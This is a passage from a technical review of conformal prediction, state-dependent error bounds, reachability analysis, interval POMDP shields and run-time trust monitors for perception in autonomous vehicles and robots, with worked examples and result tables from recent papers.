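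Suppose there are 20 groups, one of which makes up 5% of cases. With 1,999 calibration cases, coverage for that group can exceed 1 − alpha by at most 20 percentage points, which still allows sets so large that they always contain the true value. With 19,999 cases, the limit falls to 2 points. A randomized version of the method achieves coverage of exactly 1 − alpha.

In simulations with four overlapping groups, *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) found that the method of Gibbs and colleagues and a newer method both had accurate coverage in each group, while plain split conformal prediction did worse. But *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that the Gibbs method gave sets significantly larger than optimal, partly because its guarantee is stronger. The method also has to compute a new threshold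 for every new case, which matters for a vehicle that processes ten images a second.

Local weighting needs no group boundaries. It gives each calibration case a weight that falls with its distance from the new observation, then uses a weighted quantile of the scores as the bound. For a new observation at 80 km/h, a case recorded at 78 km/h counts almost fully and one recorded at 30 km/h counts very little. If only 40 of 1,000 cases have much weight, the bound is about as unstable as one computed from 40 cases. Gibbs and colleagues note that earlier methods of this kind have at most weak guarantees of conditional coverage, which hold only in the limit of infinite data. A local-weighting method was also among the less accurate ones in the four-group simulation.

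Weighting the calibration cases gives an exact guarantee when the change in the mix of observations is known. If an engineer knows how much more or less common each kind of image will be next winter, weighting the cases to match gives 95% coverage averaged over the winter mix, as Lindemann and colleagues describe. Blurred images may still have a much higher miss rate than the rest.

### Regions of the state and regions of observations

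An engineer can define groups by the true state, such as all positions within 30 cm of the lane centre, or by information available to the robot, such as blurred images or beliefs split evenly between two types of person. During operation, the robot can measure the blur in an image and read its own belief. But it cannot check whether its true position is within 30 cm of the centre, because its position estimate may be wrong.

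State regions suit analysis before deployment, because an engineer who calculates where the vehicle could go considers hypothetical true states and can look up the error bound for each. Lindemann and colleagues point out that a controller that uses an error bound changes the vehicle's actions, and therefore the distribution of errors on which the bound depends. State-based bounds help with this feedback loop, since a bound that holds at each state does not depend on how often the vehicle visits that state. A bound for a whole region is less robust, because a new controller may send the vehicle mostly to the part of the region where the estimator performs worst.

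Good coverage for observations does not imply good coverage for states. For instance, two stretches of road may look the same on camera, with 97% of the images coming from the first. An estimator that always reports the first stretch is right for 97% of these images but wrong every time the vehicle is on the second.

An estimator can also be reliable at every position but unreliable for certain images. Suppose glare blinds the camera in 4% of images at every position, and the network then estimates that the vehicle is at the left edge of the lane. If other errors are rare, the miss rate at each position stays below 5%, yet nearly every estimate made in glare is wrong. Deciding whether to trust the estimate from the current image therefore requires a guarantee for images like that one.

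### From known states to an unknown one

A simulator makes it easy to calibrate at a known state. An engineer places the vehicle 50 cm left of centre, generates images with fresh sensor noise and computes the split conformal bound. If that bound is 15 cm, an estimate at this position has a 95% chance of lying within 15 cm of it. In operation, only the estimate is known. When it is 50 cm left, the vehicle may really be 1.2 metres left, where errors of 80 cm are common and the 15 cm bound does not apply.

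Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, dealt with this inversion problem by finding one bound that holds at all states. They cover the state space with a grid in which every state lies within a distance r of some grid point, and they calibrate a bound C_j at each grid point j. At any state, the estimation error is then, with probability at least 1 − alpha, no larger than

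max over j of C_j + (L_p · L_q + 1) · r

L_p limits how much the sensor reading can change per metre of movement, and L_q limits how much the estimate can change per unit of change in the reading. Their product limits how far the estimate can shift per metre as the vehicle moves from a grid point to a nearby state. The remaining r accounts for the movement itself. The bound holds wherever the vehicle is, so it applies even when the position is unknown.

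The resulting bound can be very wide. If the worst grid bound is 80 cm, r is 5 cm and L_p · L_q is 5, the vehicle must allow for an error of 110 cm everywhere, including at positions where 15 cm would be enough. If a sudden reflection shifts the estimate by a metre within a centimetre of travel, L_p · L_q is at least 100 and the last term alone is at least 5 metres. The step between neighbouring states also compares them under the same sensor noise, so it can fail where the noise changes abruptly.

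A finer grid reduces the last term but requires more data. At 10 cm spacing, a 3.5-metre lane has 35 grid positions. With 20 headings and 10 speeds, there are 7,000 grid states, which require 133,000 images with known states at 19 images each. Yang and colleagues assume an oracle that supplies repeated measurements at each grid state, and suggest using a simulator as the oracle. They demonstrated their controller on a simulated small-scale racing car with a laser scanner. The guarantee weakens to a probability of (1 − alpha)^m after m controller updates, which is again about 1% for 90 updates at alpha = 0.05.

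Vovk's version of Mondrian prediction solves the inversion problem without using the worst bound everywhere. It lets the groups depend on the true value, even though that value is unknown in operation. The reported set contains every candidate state whose distance from the estimate is within the bound for that candidate's group. In the spam test, grouping by the true label brought the miss rates to 5.1% for legitimate email and 5.2% for spam.

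Suppose the error bound for the lane-keeping vehicle is 15 cm at positions up to 1 metre from the centre and 80 cm at positions further out. An estimate of 50 cm left of centre then gives a set with two pieces, 35 to 65 cm left and 1 to 1.3 metres left. The set includes the second piece because the estimator could easily give this estimate for a vehicle that far out. If the bounds hold at each position, the set contains the true position with 95% probability wherever the vehicle is.

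This construction still needs a bound for every state the vehicle could be in. If the engineer leaves out the outer positions because there are no calibration images from them, the set loses its second piece and shrinks to 35 to 65 cm left. If the vehicle is actually 1.2 metres left, nothing indicates that the set is wrong. A bound calibrated only inside a trusted region of states is therefore no use in operation without separate evidence that the true state is in that region.

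## Error bounds set region by region and used in reachability analysis

Reachability analysis can show that a planned manoeuvre will keep the vehicle inside the trusted region. It starts from the set of true states in which the manoeuvre may begin and computes every state the vehicle could then reach. If all the reachable sets lie inside the trusted region, the vehicle stays there as long as the estimator's errors stay within the bounds, and the engineer needs no error bounds outside it.

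Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, combined reachability analysis with error bounds that differ between parts of the state space. They call this state-dependent conformal prediction. Later in 2025, Geng and colleagues extended it to regions in more than one dimension. Both papers describe the vehicle by three equations:

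y_k = g(x_k) + v_k,  u_k = h(y_k),  x_(k+1) = f(x_k, u_k)

Here x_k is the true state at step k, and g(x_k) is the part of it that the network estimates, such as the position in the lane. The estimate is y_k and its error is v_k. The controller h turns the estimate into a command u_k, and f gives the next state. The engineer knows f, g and h, so only v_k needs a statistical bound.

### A separate bound for each box

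The method turns a set of calibration runs into error bounds in four steps.

1. Cut the state space into M boxes.
2. For each run and each box that it enters, record the largest error that occurs while the true state is in that box.
3. Give box i its own miss rate alpha_i, so that the M miss rates add up to alpha.
4. For each box, sort the recorded scores and take the one at position ceil((n_i + 1)(1 − alpha_i)), where n_i is the number of runs that entered the box. This is the bound eta_i.

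Suppose the lane-keeping vehicle has an inner box, up to 1 metre from the lane centre, and an outer box beyond it. A run whose largest errors are 12 cm in the inner box and 70 cm in the outer box adds a score of 12 to the inner list and 70 to the outer list. Each run adds only one score per box, even if it leaves the box and returns. As with other whole-run scores, the runs must be exchangeable with the new run, so they must all use the same controller.

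The union bound joins the boxes. Let E_i be the event that, at some step of a new run, the state is in box i and the error exceeds eta_i. Split conformal prediction ensures that E_i has a probability of at most alpha_i. A run that breaks its local bound anywhere must break it in at least one box, so

P(some error exceeds its local bound) ≤ P(E_1) + ... + P(E_M) ≤ alpha_1 + ... + alpha_M = alpha

Every additional box therefore costs data. If seven boxes share alpha = 0.05 equally, each has a miss rate of 0.05/7, or about 0.71%. The conformal formula gives a finite bound only if

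n_i ≥ 7/0.05 − 1 = 139

The bound is infinite with 138 runs. If 1,500 runs enter the box, it is the tenth-largest score.

Requiring 139 runs that enter the box is stricter than the union bound requires. Suppose one run in ten enters the outer box. A run that enters has at most a 0.71% chance of a miss there, so misses in the box occur in at most 0.07% of all runs, a tenth of the box's allowance. Giving a score of zero to every run that stays out would use the full allowance and produce a smaller bound, which would be finite with only 139 runs in total. But up to 7.1% of the runs that enter the box could then have a miss in it.

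### Why the reachable sets hold

Let H(x) be the error bound for the box that contains state x. A reachability tool starts from X_0, the set of possible starting states. It then computes sets X_1, X_2 and so on, where X_(k+1) contains every state that can follow a state x_k in X_k when the error is at most H(x_k).

Every run starts in X_0. If the state at step k is in X_k and the error respects its local bound, the tool has allowed for that error, so the next state is in X_(k+1). By induction, a run whose errors all respect their local bounds stays inside the sets to the end. The probability that any error during the run exceeds its local bound is at most alpha, so the sets contain the whole run with a probability of at least 1 − alpha.

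This argument uses H only at states inside the reachable sets, so an infinite bound does no harm in a box that the sets never enter. An engineer can therefore leave the bound infinite in boxes with too few calibration runs. If the sets do enter such a box, the tool must allow for any estimate there, and the verification will probably fail.

The reachable sets are usually larger than they need to be, because the analysis allows the error to take any value within its bound at each step. It therefore covers error patterns that a real estimator is unlikely to produce, such as jumping from 15 cm left to 15 cm right ten times a second.

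### Choosing the boxes

Good cuts separate places where the estimator does well from places where it does badly. A box that mixes the two gets a bound wide enough for the bad part. Geng and colleagues choose the cuts and the miss rates together, by minimizing a loss:

sum over all boxes i and all samples in box i of gamma^t · w_i · eta_i

The weight w_i is the number of samples in the box, so wide bounds count for more in places the vehicle visits often. The factor gamma^t, where t is the time step, gives more weight to early errors, because an early error makes every later reachable set larger. With gamma = 0.9, a sample at step 22 counts about a tenth as much as one at the start.

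Letting the miss rates differ between boxes can make the bounds smaller overall. Suppose two boxes share a total miss rate of 5%. At 2.5% each, their bounds are 10 cm and 80 cm. If the errors in the first box are tightly bunched, cutting its miss rate to 1% might raise its bound only to 11 cm. The second box can then have a miss rate of 4%, which might lower its bound to 60 cm.

The loss jumps whenever a cut moves past a data point, so it has no useful gradient for an optimizer. Geng and colleagues use a genetic algorithm instead. It starts with 1,000 random partitions, keeps the better half in each generation, and refills the population by mixing the cuts and miss rates of two survivors and randomly changing some of these values. Over 100 generations, it evaluates about 51,000 candidates. Computing the reachable sets for a single candidate took roughly 100 hours or more in their experiments,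 so the search uses a simpler loss.

As with time weights, a separate set of runs must supply the scores for the final bounds.

Some boxes may contain no data. Geng and colleagues propose merging each empty box with the neighbour that has the smallest bound. The guarantee still holds if the boxes are merged before the final calibration, because it covers only how often a new run violates a bound. But the estimator may be far less accurate in the part that had no data than the bound suggests, and a new controller that steers the system there could expose the larger errors.

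### When a set spans several boxes

A reachable set often crosses the boundary between two regions with different error bounds. Suppose the lane-keeping vehicle could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 metres left of centre, and the error bound is 15 cm within 1 metre of centre and 80 cm beyond that. The tool must follow two branches, one for each bound. If every branch split in two at each step, there would be 1,024 branches after ten steps.

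Both papers use Verisig, a tool that represents each reachable set as a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that covers the approximation error. Many of the branches overlap, so Waite and colleagues delete a branch when it lies entirely inside the bounding box of another. With seven boxes, this cut the average computing time from 11,605 to 5,249 seconds without enlarging the sets. A more aggressive version took 3,096 seconds but increased the largest set by about a third.

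Geng and colleagues also limit the number of branches to B. When there are more, a clustering algorithm sorts them into B groups by the midpoints of their bounding boxes. The tool replaces each group with one Taylor model, with the group's average polynomial and an interval wide enough to contain every member. The result is still a valid reachable set, although it also contains the gaps between the branches in each group.

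### Mountain Car

In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car with a weak engine must get out of a valley. It climbs the left slope to gain momentum, then drives up the right one. The car's position ranges from −1.2 to 0.6. One network estimates the position from a 400 by 600 pixel greyscale image, and a second network controls the engine. The controller also receives the true velocity, so only the position is estimated.

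Geng and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps each, using 500 to choose the boxes, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 to test them. They compared the reachable sets with those from time-weighted bounds, which depend on the step instead of the position. The table gives the total width of the sets over all steps, the largest width at any step, the computing time, and the share of test runs that stayed within the error bounds at every step. The boxes have equal miss rates.

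| Bounds | Summed width | Largest width | Hours | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 boxes | 9.845 | 0.456 | 116 | 95.1% |
| 3 boxes | 6.072 | 0.203 | 100 | 95.3% |
| 4 boxes | 5.266 | 0.168 | 107 | 95.4% |
| 5 boxes | 5.141 | 0.163 | 131 | 94.7% |
| 6 boxes | 4.933 | 0.154 | 159 | 94.7% |
| 7 boxes | 4.360 | 0.115 | 256 | 95.2% |
| Time weights, best result | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48 | 94.2% |
| Time weights, worst result | 6.611 | 0.225 | 49 | 95.3% |

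Using seven boxes gave a summed width 21% below that of the best time-weighted bounds but took about five times as much computation. With two boxes, the bounds were much wider than the time-weighted ones because each box still contained both accurate and inaccurate positions. With three boxes, they were wider than the best time-weighted bounds but narrower than two of the other three time-weighted results.

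The time weights were fitted to 50, 100, 150 or 200 runs, and the width did not rise or fall steadily with that number. This suggests that the random choice of runs can change the width by up to a fifth, so the small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The steady fall in width from two boxes to seven is better evidence. Geng and colleagues also point to their higher test coverage, 95.2% against 94.2%. With 2,000 test runs, each figure has a sampling error of about half a percentage point, and the limited number of calibration runs adds a similar error, so the two methods may not differ in coverage.

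Placing the cuts well mattered as much as having more of them. When Waite and colleagues used five boxes of equal size, the largest reachable set was 0.520 wide, compared with 0.163 for five boxes chosen by the genetic algorithm. With seven boxes, giving more weight to early steps reduced the largest width from 0.145 to 0.115 and nearly halved the computing time. Unequal miss rates made little difference in this problem, and with seven boxes the summed width was practically the same.

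The images in the calibration and test runs had the same blur, which the network had never seen in training. Geng and colleagues describe this as a test under distribution shift, but conformal prediction assumes nothing about the training images. The experiment shows that the method can certify a network under unfamiliar conditions if the engineer calibrates under those conditions. It does not test what happens if the blur changes after calibration.

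The runs started anywhere from −0.55 to −0.45, but for their numerical comparison, Waite and colleagues computed the sets only for starts from −0.51 to −0.49, a fifth of that range. The 5% miss rate is an average over the whole range, so if all the misses fell in that fifth, a quarter of the runs starting there would have one. An engineer who wants a 95% guarantee for the narrower range should calibrate with runs that start in it. Waite and colleagues also computed the sets for the full range with seven boxes, and found them narrower than the time-weighted sets at every step.

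### A racing car with a laser scanner

Geng and colleagues simulate a one-tenth-scale racing car that drives round a corner between walls, which it observes through 21 laser ranges. A network uses these ranges to estimate how far the car's heading and position are from a reference path. A particle filter, which keeps 2,000 guesses about where the car is, then refines the estimate. The controller steers fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of the combined estimate.

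The largest errors occurred near the corner, so Geng and colleagues divided the two position coordinates into boxes and left speed and heading undivided. They simulated 4,000 runs of 50 steps each and used 1,000 to choose the boxes, 1,000 to set the bounds and 2,000 to test the bounds. Four cuts in one direction and three in the other made 20 boxes, but the runs entered only nine.

The improvement over time weights was much smaller than in Mountain Car. With these nine boxes and unequal miss rates, the reachable sets had a total area of 2.456 square metres, compared with 2.469 for the best time-weighted bounds. The verified distance to the nearest wall was 20.95 cm, compared with 19.99 cm at best for the time-weighted bounds. The computation took 213 hours for the nine boxes and 196 to 253 hours for the time weights.

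A likely reason is that the car drives round the corner only once and reaches it at about the same step in every run, so a bound for that step works almost as well as a bound for that location. In Mountain Car, the car swings back over positions it has already passed, so a bound tied to position can cover both visits.

The error bounds for the boxes were also somewhat looser than necessary. Their test coverage was 97.5%, well above the 95% target, compared with 94.6% and 94.7% for the two best time-weighted results. Geng and colleagues attribute the excess to the union bound over boxes and suggest weighting the boxes in the same way as time steps. A run's score would then be its largest weighted error in any box, and a single conformal bound on that score would cover all the boxes without dividing alpha among them.

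Most of the branching came from the controller. Whenever the range of possible estimates included zero, the car might steer either way, and the tool had to compute both cases. With a limit of 25 branches, the computation took 49 hours, but the verified distance to the wall was only 9 cm. With a limit of 100, it took 109 hours and the distance was 20.95 cm. Raising the limit to 500 took 336 hours and did not increase the distance, because the car passes closest to the wall before there are many branches.

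### Counting how often perception confuses one state with another

A box's bound limits how large the error can be but doesn't show how often the error gets that large. An estimator that is 80 cm off in 2% of runs may get much the same bound as one that is 80 cm off in every run. When perception has only a few possible outputs, an engineer can count how often each one occurs in each state.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, did this for an emergency brake whose network reports whether there is an obstacle. They divide the states into bins and compute a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the detection rate in each, this time with an upper and a lower limit. By a union bound, all the intervals in a set of 20 bins hold together with 95% confidence if each holds with 99.75% confidence. A model-checking program then finds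 the lowest probability of stopping in time consistent with the intervals.

An interval for a bin covers only the average rate in that bin. In a synthetic test, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues made the detection rate fall smoothly with distance, from 62% at 30 metres to 38% at 40 metres. If one bin spans this range and its images are spread evenly, its average rate is about 50%. With 1,000 images, a 95% interval runs from about 47% to 53%, which excludes both 62% and 38%. They therefore fit a smooth curve to the data, measure how much it changes across each bin, and widen the interval by that amount on both sides. With this widening, the computed range for the probability of stopping safely contained the true value at every bin size they tried, whereas without it the range did so only when the bins were very small. The proof assumes that the fitted curve does not understate the change within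 a bin, which cannot be checked from the intervals.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) apply a similar method to Mountain Car. They divide position and speed into a grid and count how often errors of each size occur in each cell. They also check whether the intervals still fit data from a new environment.

These analyses take place before deployment. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses the intervals while the system is running. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models a system whose state changes at random in response to actions and whose controller sees only observations that depend on the state. In an interval POMDP, the probability of each observation in each state is known only to lie between two limits. A shield is a safety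 filter that removes unsafe actions from a finite list.

One of Scarbro and Mangal's test problems is an aircraft taxiing along a runway centreline. Its 16 states are the 15 combinations of five sideways positions and three headings, plus a failure state. Perception outputs one of 16 labels. The researchers use labelled images to count how often each true state produces each label, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each of the 256 rates. For all the intervals to hold with 95% confidence, each can have at most about a 0.02% chance of being wrong.

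Because the rates are uncertain, Bayes' rule no longer gives a single belief. Suppose the probability that the aircraft is on the centreline is between 0.4 and 0.6 before a new image, and that it does not move. Perception reports "centred", which it does in 70% to 90% of images when the aircraft is centred and in 20% to 40% when it is not. The lowest probability consistent with all this is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

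and the highest is

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.87

The shield keeps lower and upper limits of this kind for every state. With many states, the exact set of possible beliefs becomes too complicated to track, so the shield computes a larger set by solving one linear program for each limit. It relies on an ordinary shield that lists the acceptable actions for each known state. An action passes only if, for every belief within the limits, the states where it is acceptable have a total probability of at least a chosen threshold. If going straight is acceptable only on the centreline, it passes at a threshold of 0.5 in this example but not at 0.6.

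Scarbro and Mangal write the threshold as beta, which is unrelated to the beta in failure-rate bounds. They prove that if the intervals contain the true rates, the system stays safe for H steps with a probability of at least

(threshold × gamma)^H

where gamma is the lowest probability that an acceptable action keeps the system in its safe set for one step. It was 1 in all their test problems. Even so, a threshold of 0.95 guarantees only 36% over 20 steps. A guarantee of 95% would require a threshold of about 0.997.

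The observation model also assumes that the confusion rate depends only on the current state, not on earlier perception outputs. Real errors often persist, as when the sun blinds a camera for two seconds. If perception misreads a state in 10% of images, the probability of three misreadings in a row is 0.1% under the model, but close to 10% if glare causes them all. The shield would treat the repeated label as strong evidence and could approve the wrong action. Calibration on whole runs avoids this problem, but confusion rates, like error bounds for individual states, can remain valid when the controller changes, an advantage that Scarbro and Mangal stress.

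### How the interval shield performed

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields in simulation, with a trained controller proposing the actions. A run failed if it left the safe states, and got stuck if the shield blocked every action. The table covers the taxiing problem and a grid problem, in which a robot must avoid obstacles with only three possible observations for 50 states. Each entry gives the shares of 200 runs that failed, got stuck and finished safely, at the threshold with the fewest failures.

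| Shield | Taxiing: failed / stuck / safe | Obstacles: failed / stuck / safe |
|---|---|---|
| Interval beliefs | 25.5% / 21.5% / 53% | 5.5% / 80.5% / 14% |
| Sampled interval beliefs | 26.5% / 26.5% / 47% | 8.5% / 86% / 5.5% |
| Single belief from estimated rates | 35.5% / 15.5% / 49% | 16% / 52.5% / 31.5% |
| Latest observation only | 8.5% / 91.5% / 0% | 1% / 99% / 0% |
| List of possible states, without probabilities | 9% / 91% / 0% | 1% / 99% / 0% |

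The last two shields failed rarely because they blocked nearly everything. The interval shield reduced failures by about 10 percentage points in both problems compared with the single-belief shield. The shields ranked in the same order when Scarbro and Mangal searched the intervals for the confusion rates that caused the most failures. But with thresholds chosen to maximize the number of runs completed safely, the single-belief shield completed more, at 63% of taxiing runs and 42% of obstacle runs, compared with 53% and 31% for the interval shield.

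The proven guarantee was far below the observed safety rate. In the taxiing problem at a threshold of 0.95, the guaranteed probability of avoiding failure was 36%, while 66% of runs avoided it. Neither figure would be acceptable for an aircraft. Scarbro and Mangal suggest that the same image can be consistent with several positions, an ambiguity that no shield can correct.

They also compared their shields with the one in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), which builds a conformal set of possible states from the current image and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. On simulated taxiing data, this shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5% at 99.5% confidence. At 95% confidence, it never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs. The conformal guarantee covers only one step at a time, and misses can add up over 20 steps, which partly explains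 the high failure rate. On the same data, the interval shield failed in 32% of runs and got stuck in 46%. Unlike the conformal shield, it can use earlier images to rule out states.

Using history this way takes much more computation. On the taxiing problem, the interval shield took 83 milliseconds per decision, barely fast enough for a system that processes ten images a second, while the single belief took about 9 microseconds. The interval computation was impractical for a pole-balancing problem with 82 states and a fuel-planning problem with 344. It was also unnecessary for pole balancing, because one observation nearly identifies the state, and at least 97% of runs finished safely under every shield that Scarbro and Mangal could run.

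## Deciding at run time whether an estimate can be trusted

A robot that cannot bound an estimate's error may still be able to tell when not to use the estimate. The lane-keeping vehicle can compute an inference score, a number that predicts whether its inference will be reliable, and compare it with a threshold. Cases that pass make up the trusted region. Otherwise, the vehicle slows down or hands control to a human. It can compute the score only from information available to it, such as its images, network outputs and belief.

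Such a rule can accept a bad estimate (a false acceptance), which threatens safety, or reject a good one (a false rejection), which reduces performance because the vehicle slows down unnecessarily. A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but adds false rejections. Reducing both requires a better score.

### The estimator's own confidence

The score that takes the least computation comes from the network that makes the estimate. From one image, the network outputs a class probability, a predicted spread or the width of an interval. It learned to produce this output from its training data, so it can assign high confidence to a wrong estimate when an image is unlike that data. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) found that blurring medical scans lowered a single network's accuracy but barely changed its confidence, while disagreement among three networks rose by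 about 31%.

Interval width is a poor guide to whether the interval is correct. Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, measured this on 18 data sets with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a worse score than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is chance. Width scored 0.72 for predicting large errors but 0.38 for predicting that the interval missed the true value. Wide intervals miss less often, so a rule that rejects them discards many correct intervals and keeps many that miss.

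### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task. Every network receives the same observation, and the spread of their answers is the score. Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2025), in *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, used three networks to estimate the distance to the car ahead from two cameras. Each network outputs a mean m_i and a variance s_i², and the ensemble combines them as

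m = average of m_i,  s² = average of (s_i² + m_i²) − m²

If the three means are 18, 20 and 22 metres and each network's standard deviation is 1 metre, s is about 1.9 metres. If all three means are 20 metres, s is 1 metre. Li and colleagues call s heuristic because no true value of it exists to train on. They use |error|/s as the nonconformity score to turn s into an interval. The intervals widened in simulated heavy rain and at night, although the networks had trained only on clear noon images. This widening is a useful warning, but a guarantee calibrated in clear weather does not apply in rain.

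Disagreement fails as a warning when the networks make the same mistake. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes that highly correlated networks give a narrow spread even if their shared prediction is inaccurate. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) reports an example from a simulated robot that pushes a block, where three networks predict what the camera will show next. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.8 times its former value, while disagreement fell by 23%. A disagreement alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, but not the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did, so the score led to false rejection under new lighting as well as false acceptance on the slippery floor.

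According to Khan and Šiljak, this happens because each network receives the speed of the robot's pusher directly and does not use the block's responses to earlier pushes, which would show a change in friction. They therefore expect no improvement from a more varied ensemble. Comparing each prediction with the next real image did reveal the slippery floor, but only after the robot had acted.

Even where disagreement between models ranks cases well, it can be a poor guide to the size of the error. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering data sets. For the 11 methods that always give an interval, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value on average only 40% to 75% of the time under the most severe shifts, such as data beyond the training range.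 Ensembles still ranked their errors correctly but understated their size.

### Distance from the training data

A distance score measures how far the features that a network computes from an image lie from those of the training images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that this detects atypical features rather than new kinds of input. If the network never learned the features that distinguish a new input, the distance stays small. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that distance scores easily catch inputs far from the training data but often miss those close to it. The score can also miss a slippery floor, which may look exactly like a dry one. False rejections are common too. For example, a new billboard beside the road can make an image unusual without affecting the lane estimate.

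Weighted conformal prediction has a similar built-in rejection rule, because its interval becomes infinite when too few calibration cases resemble the new one. Under the most severe shifts that Lawal and colleagues tested, the interval was infinite in 85% of cases on average. On a data set of concrete strengths, only 67% of the few finite intervals contained the true value.

### A classifier trained to predict failure

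Engineers can also train a classifier on past cases with known outcomes. It can take the raw observations or any of the scores above as input, and it outputs a probability of failure or a decision to accept or reject. Rubi and Katz trained one together with the interval network. It predicted when the interval would miss the true value with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.58 for ensemble disagreement. Hu's road-crossing study also relies on a trained classifier.

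*RoboMonitor* (2026) tested a trained monitor on a real robot that packs reels. Over 40 trials, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures and triggered no unnecessary recoveries. With only 18 failures, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate is wide, from about 59% to 96%. Trained classifiers generally face a shortage of failures to learn from, because a good estimator seldom produces them. These classifiers may also miss kinds of failure that never occurred in training.

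### Neural predictive monitoring

*Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021) combines a learned state estimator, a safety classifier, conformal prediction and a learned rejection rule in one monitor. The monitor uses a short sequence of noisy, incomplete observations to predict whether the observed system will reach an unsafe state within a fixed time. In one test problem, it must predict from noisy measurements of a pendulum's energy alone whether the pendulum will tip more than 30 degrees from upright.

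Cairoli and colleagues compared two designs. The end-to-end design uses one network to map observations directly to "safe" or "unsafe". The two-step design uses one network to estimate the sequence of states and another to classify that sequence. They first trained these two networks separately, then trained them together so that the classifier could adapt to the estimator's errors. They used simulation to obtain the true states and labels for 50,000 training, 8,500 calibration and 10,000 test sequences.

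The estimator's conformal region is, as usual, its estimate plus or minus the calibrated error bound. For the classifier, a label's nonconformity score is one minus the likelihood the network gives it. The label's p-value is roughly the share of calibration cases whose true label has a score at least as high. The classifier's conformal region contains every label whose p-value exceeds alpha.

The p-values also yield two inference scores. Credibility is the larger p-value, which belongs to the predicted label. Confidence is one minus the smaller p-value. If "unsafe" has a p-value of 0.60 and "safe" has 0.01, credibility is 0.60 and confidence is 0.99, so "unsafe" fits well and "safe" does not. With p-values of 0.30 and 0.20, confidence drops to 0.80 because both labels are plausible. With 0.03 and 0.01, confidence is 0.99 but credibility is 0.03, because neither label fits. At alpha = 0.05,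 the regions in these three examples contain one label, both labels and no label, respectively.

Confidence and credibility both depend on the classifier's own likelihoods. If the classifier gives a wrong answer a very high likelihood, both scores are high and the error goes undetected.

To decide which predictions to accept, Cairoli and colleagues computed both scores for the calibration cases and marked which predictions were wrong. They then trained a support vector classifier to draw a straight line between right and wrong predictions, using the two scores as coordinates.

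### Results on six simulated systems

The six test systems ranged from a two-variable neuron model to a helicopter model with 28 variables. Coverage of the state estimator's regions was 94.5% to 95.4%, against a target of 95%. The rejection rate averaged about 9% for the two-step design and 11% for the end-to-end design. The table gives two-step results for five of the systems. The column on missed dangers shows the number of wrong predictions of "safe" and how many of them the rule rejected.

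| System | Classifier accuracy | Errors caught | Missed dangers caught | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 98.4% | 91.1% | 81 of 91 | 10.0% |
| Coupled oscillators | 99.7% | 100% | 17 of 17 | 3.5% |
| Three water tanks | 98.9% | 96.3% | 52 of 56 | 10.5% |
| Enzyme reactions | 99.2% | 100% | 52 of 52 | 6.1% |
| Helicopter | 99.8% | 100% | 8 of 8 | 4.0% |

Most of the rule's rejections on the pendulum were unnecessary. It rejected about 1,000 of the 10,000 test cases, but only 144 of those predictions were wrong. It also accepted ten wrong predictions of "safe".

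The conformal guarantee covers only the regions, and nothing in the method limits how many errors the rejection rule accepts. An engineer could certify a finished rule by applying the binomial bound described earlier to independent cases not used to build it. For example, if 10 of roughly 9,000 accepted cases were missed dangers, the true rate of missed dangers among accepted cases would be at most 0.22%, with 99% confidence.

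A working monitor receives observations in sequence, so Cairoli and colleagues also tested overlapping windows cut from longer runs. These windows are not exchangeable, so the guarantee no longer applies. Coverage of the safety label still stayed between 93.6% and 95.8% in the two-step design, probably because the calibration and test runs came from the same source. Rejection was less robust, as the average rejection rate rose to about 17% and the rule detected only 82% of errors on the neuron model.

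Active learning also breaks exchangeability. Cairoli and colleagues added cases that the rule had rejected from a pool of 50,000, with their true labels, to the training and calibration sets. This reduced the average rejection rate to 6% for the two-step design, and coverage of the safety label rose above 97%. But the guarantee no longer held, because the calibration set now had a larger share of difficult cases than the test set. Calibrating on fresh cases from the original distribution would restore it.

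When Cairoli and colleagues increased the sensor noise in the water tank problem, accuracy fell and rejections rose, but the rule caught a smaller share of the errors. An increase in rejections can therefore indicate a change in conditions even when the rule has become less reliable. A later tutorial, *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023), extended the approach to systems with random motion and to predictions of how close a system will come to breaking a requirement.

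### Why selection spoils calibration

If sets are calibrated on all cases but used only in trusted ones, they can miss more often than the calibrated rate. Suppose a network gives narrow intervals for 500 of 1,000 images and wide ones for the other 500, and calibration on all the images leads to 50 misses, or 5%. If 45 of those misses occur among the narrow intervals and the vehicle trusts only the narrow intervals, its miss rate is 45/500, or 9%.

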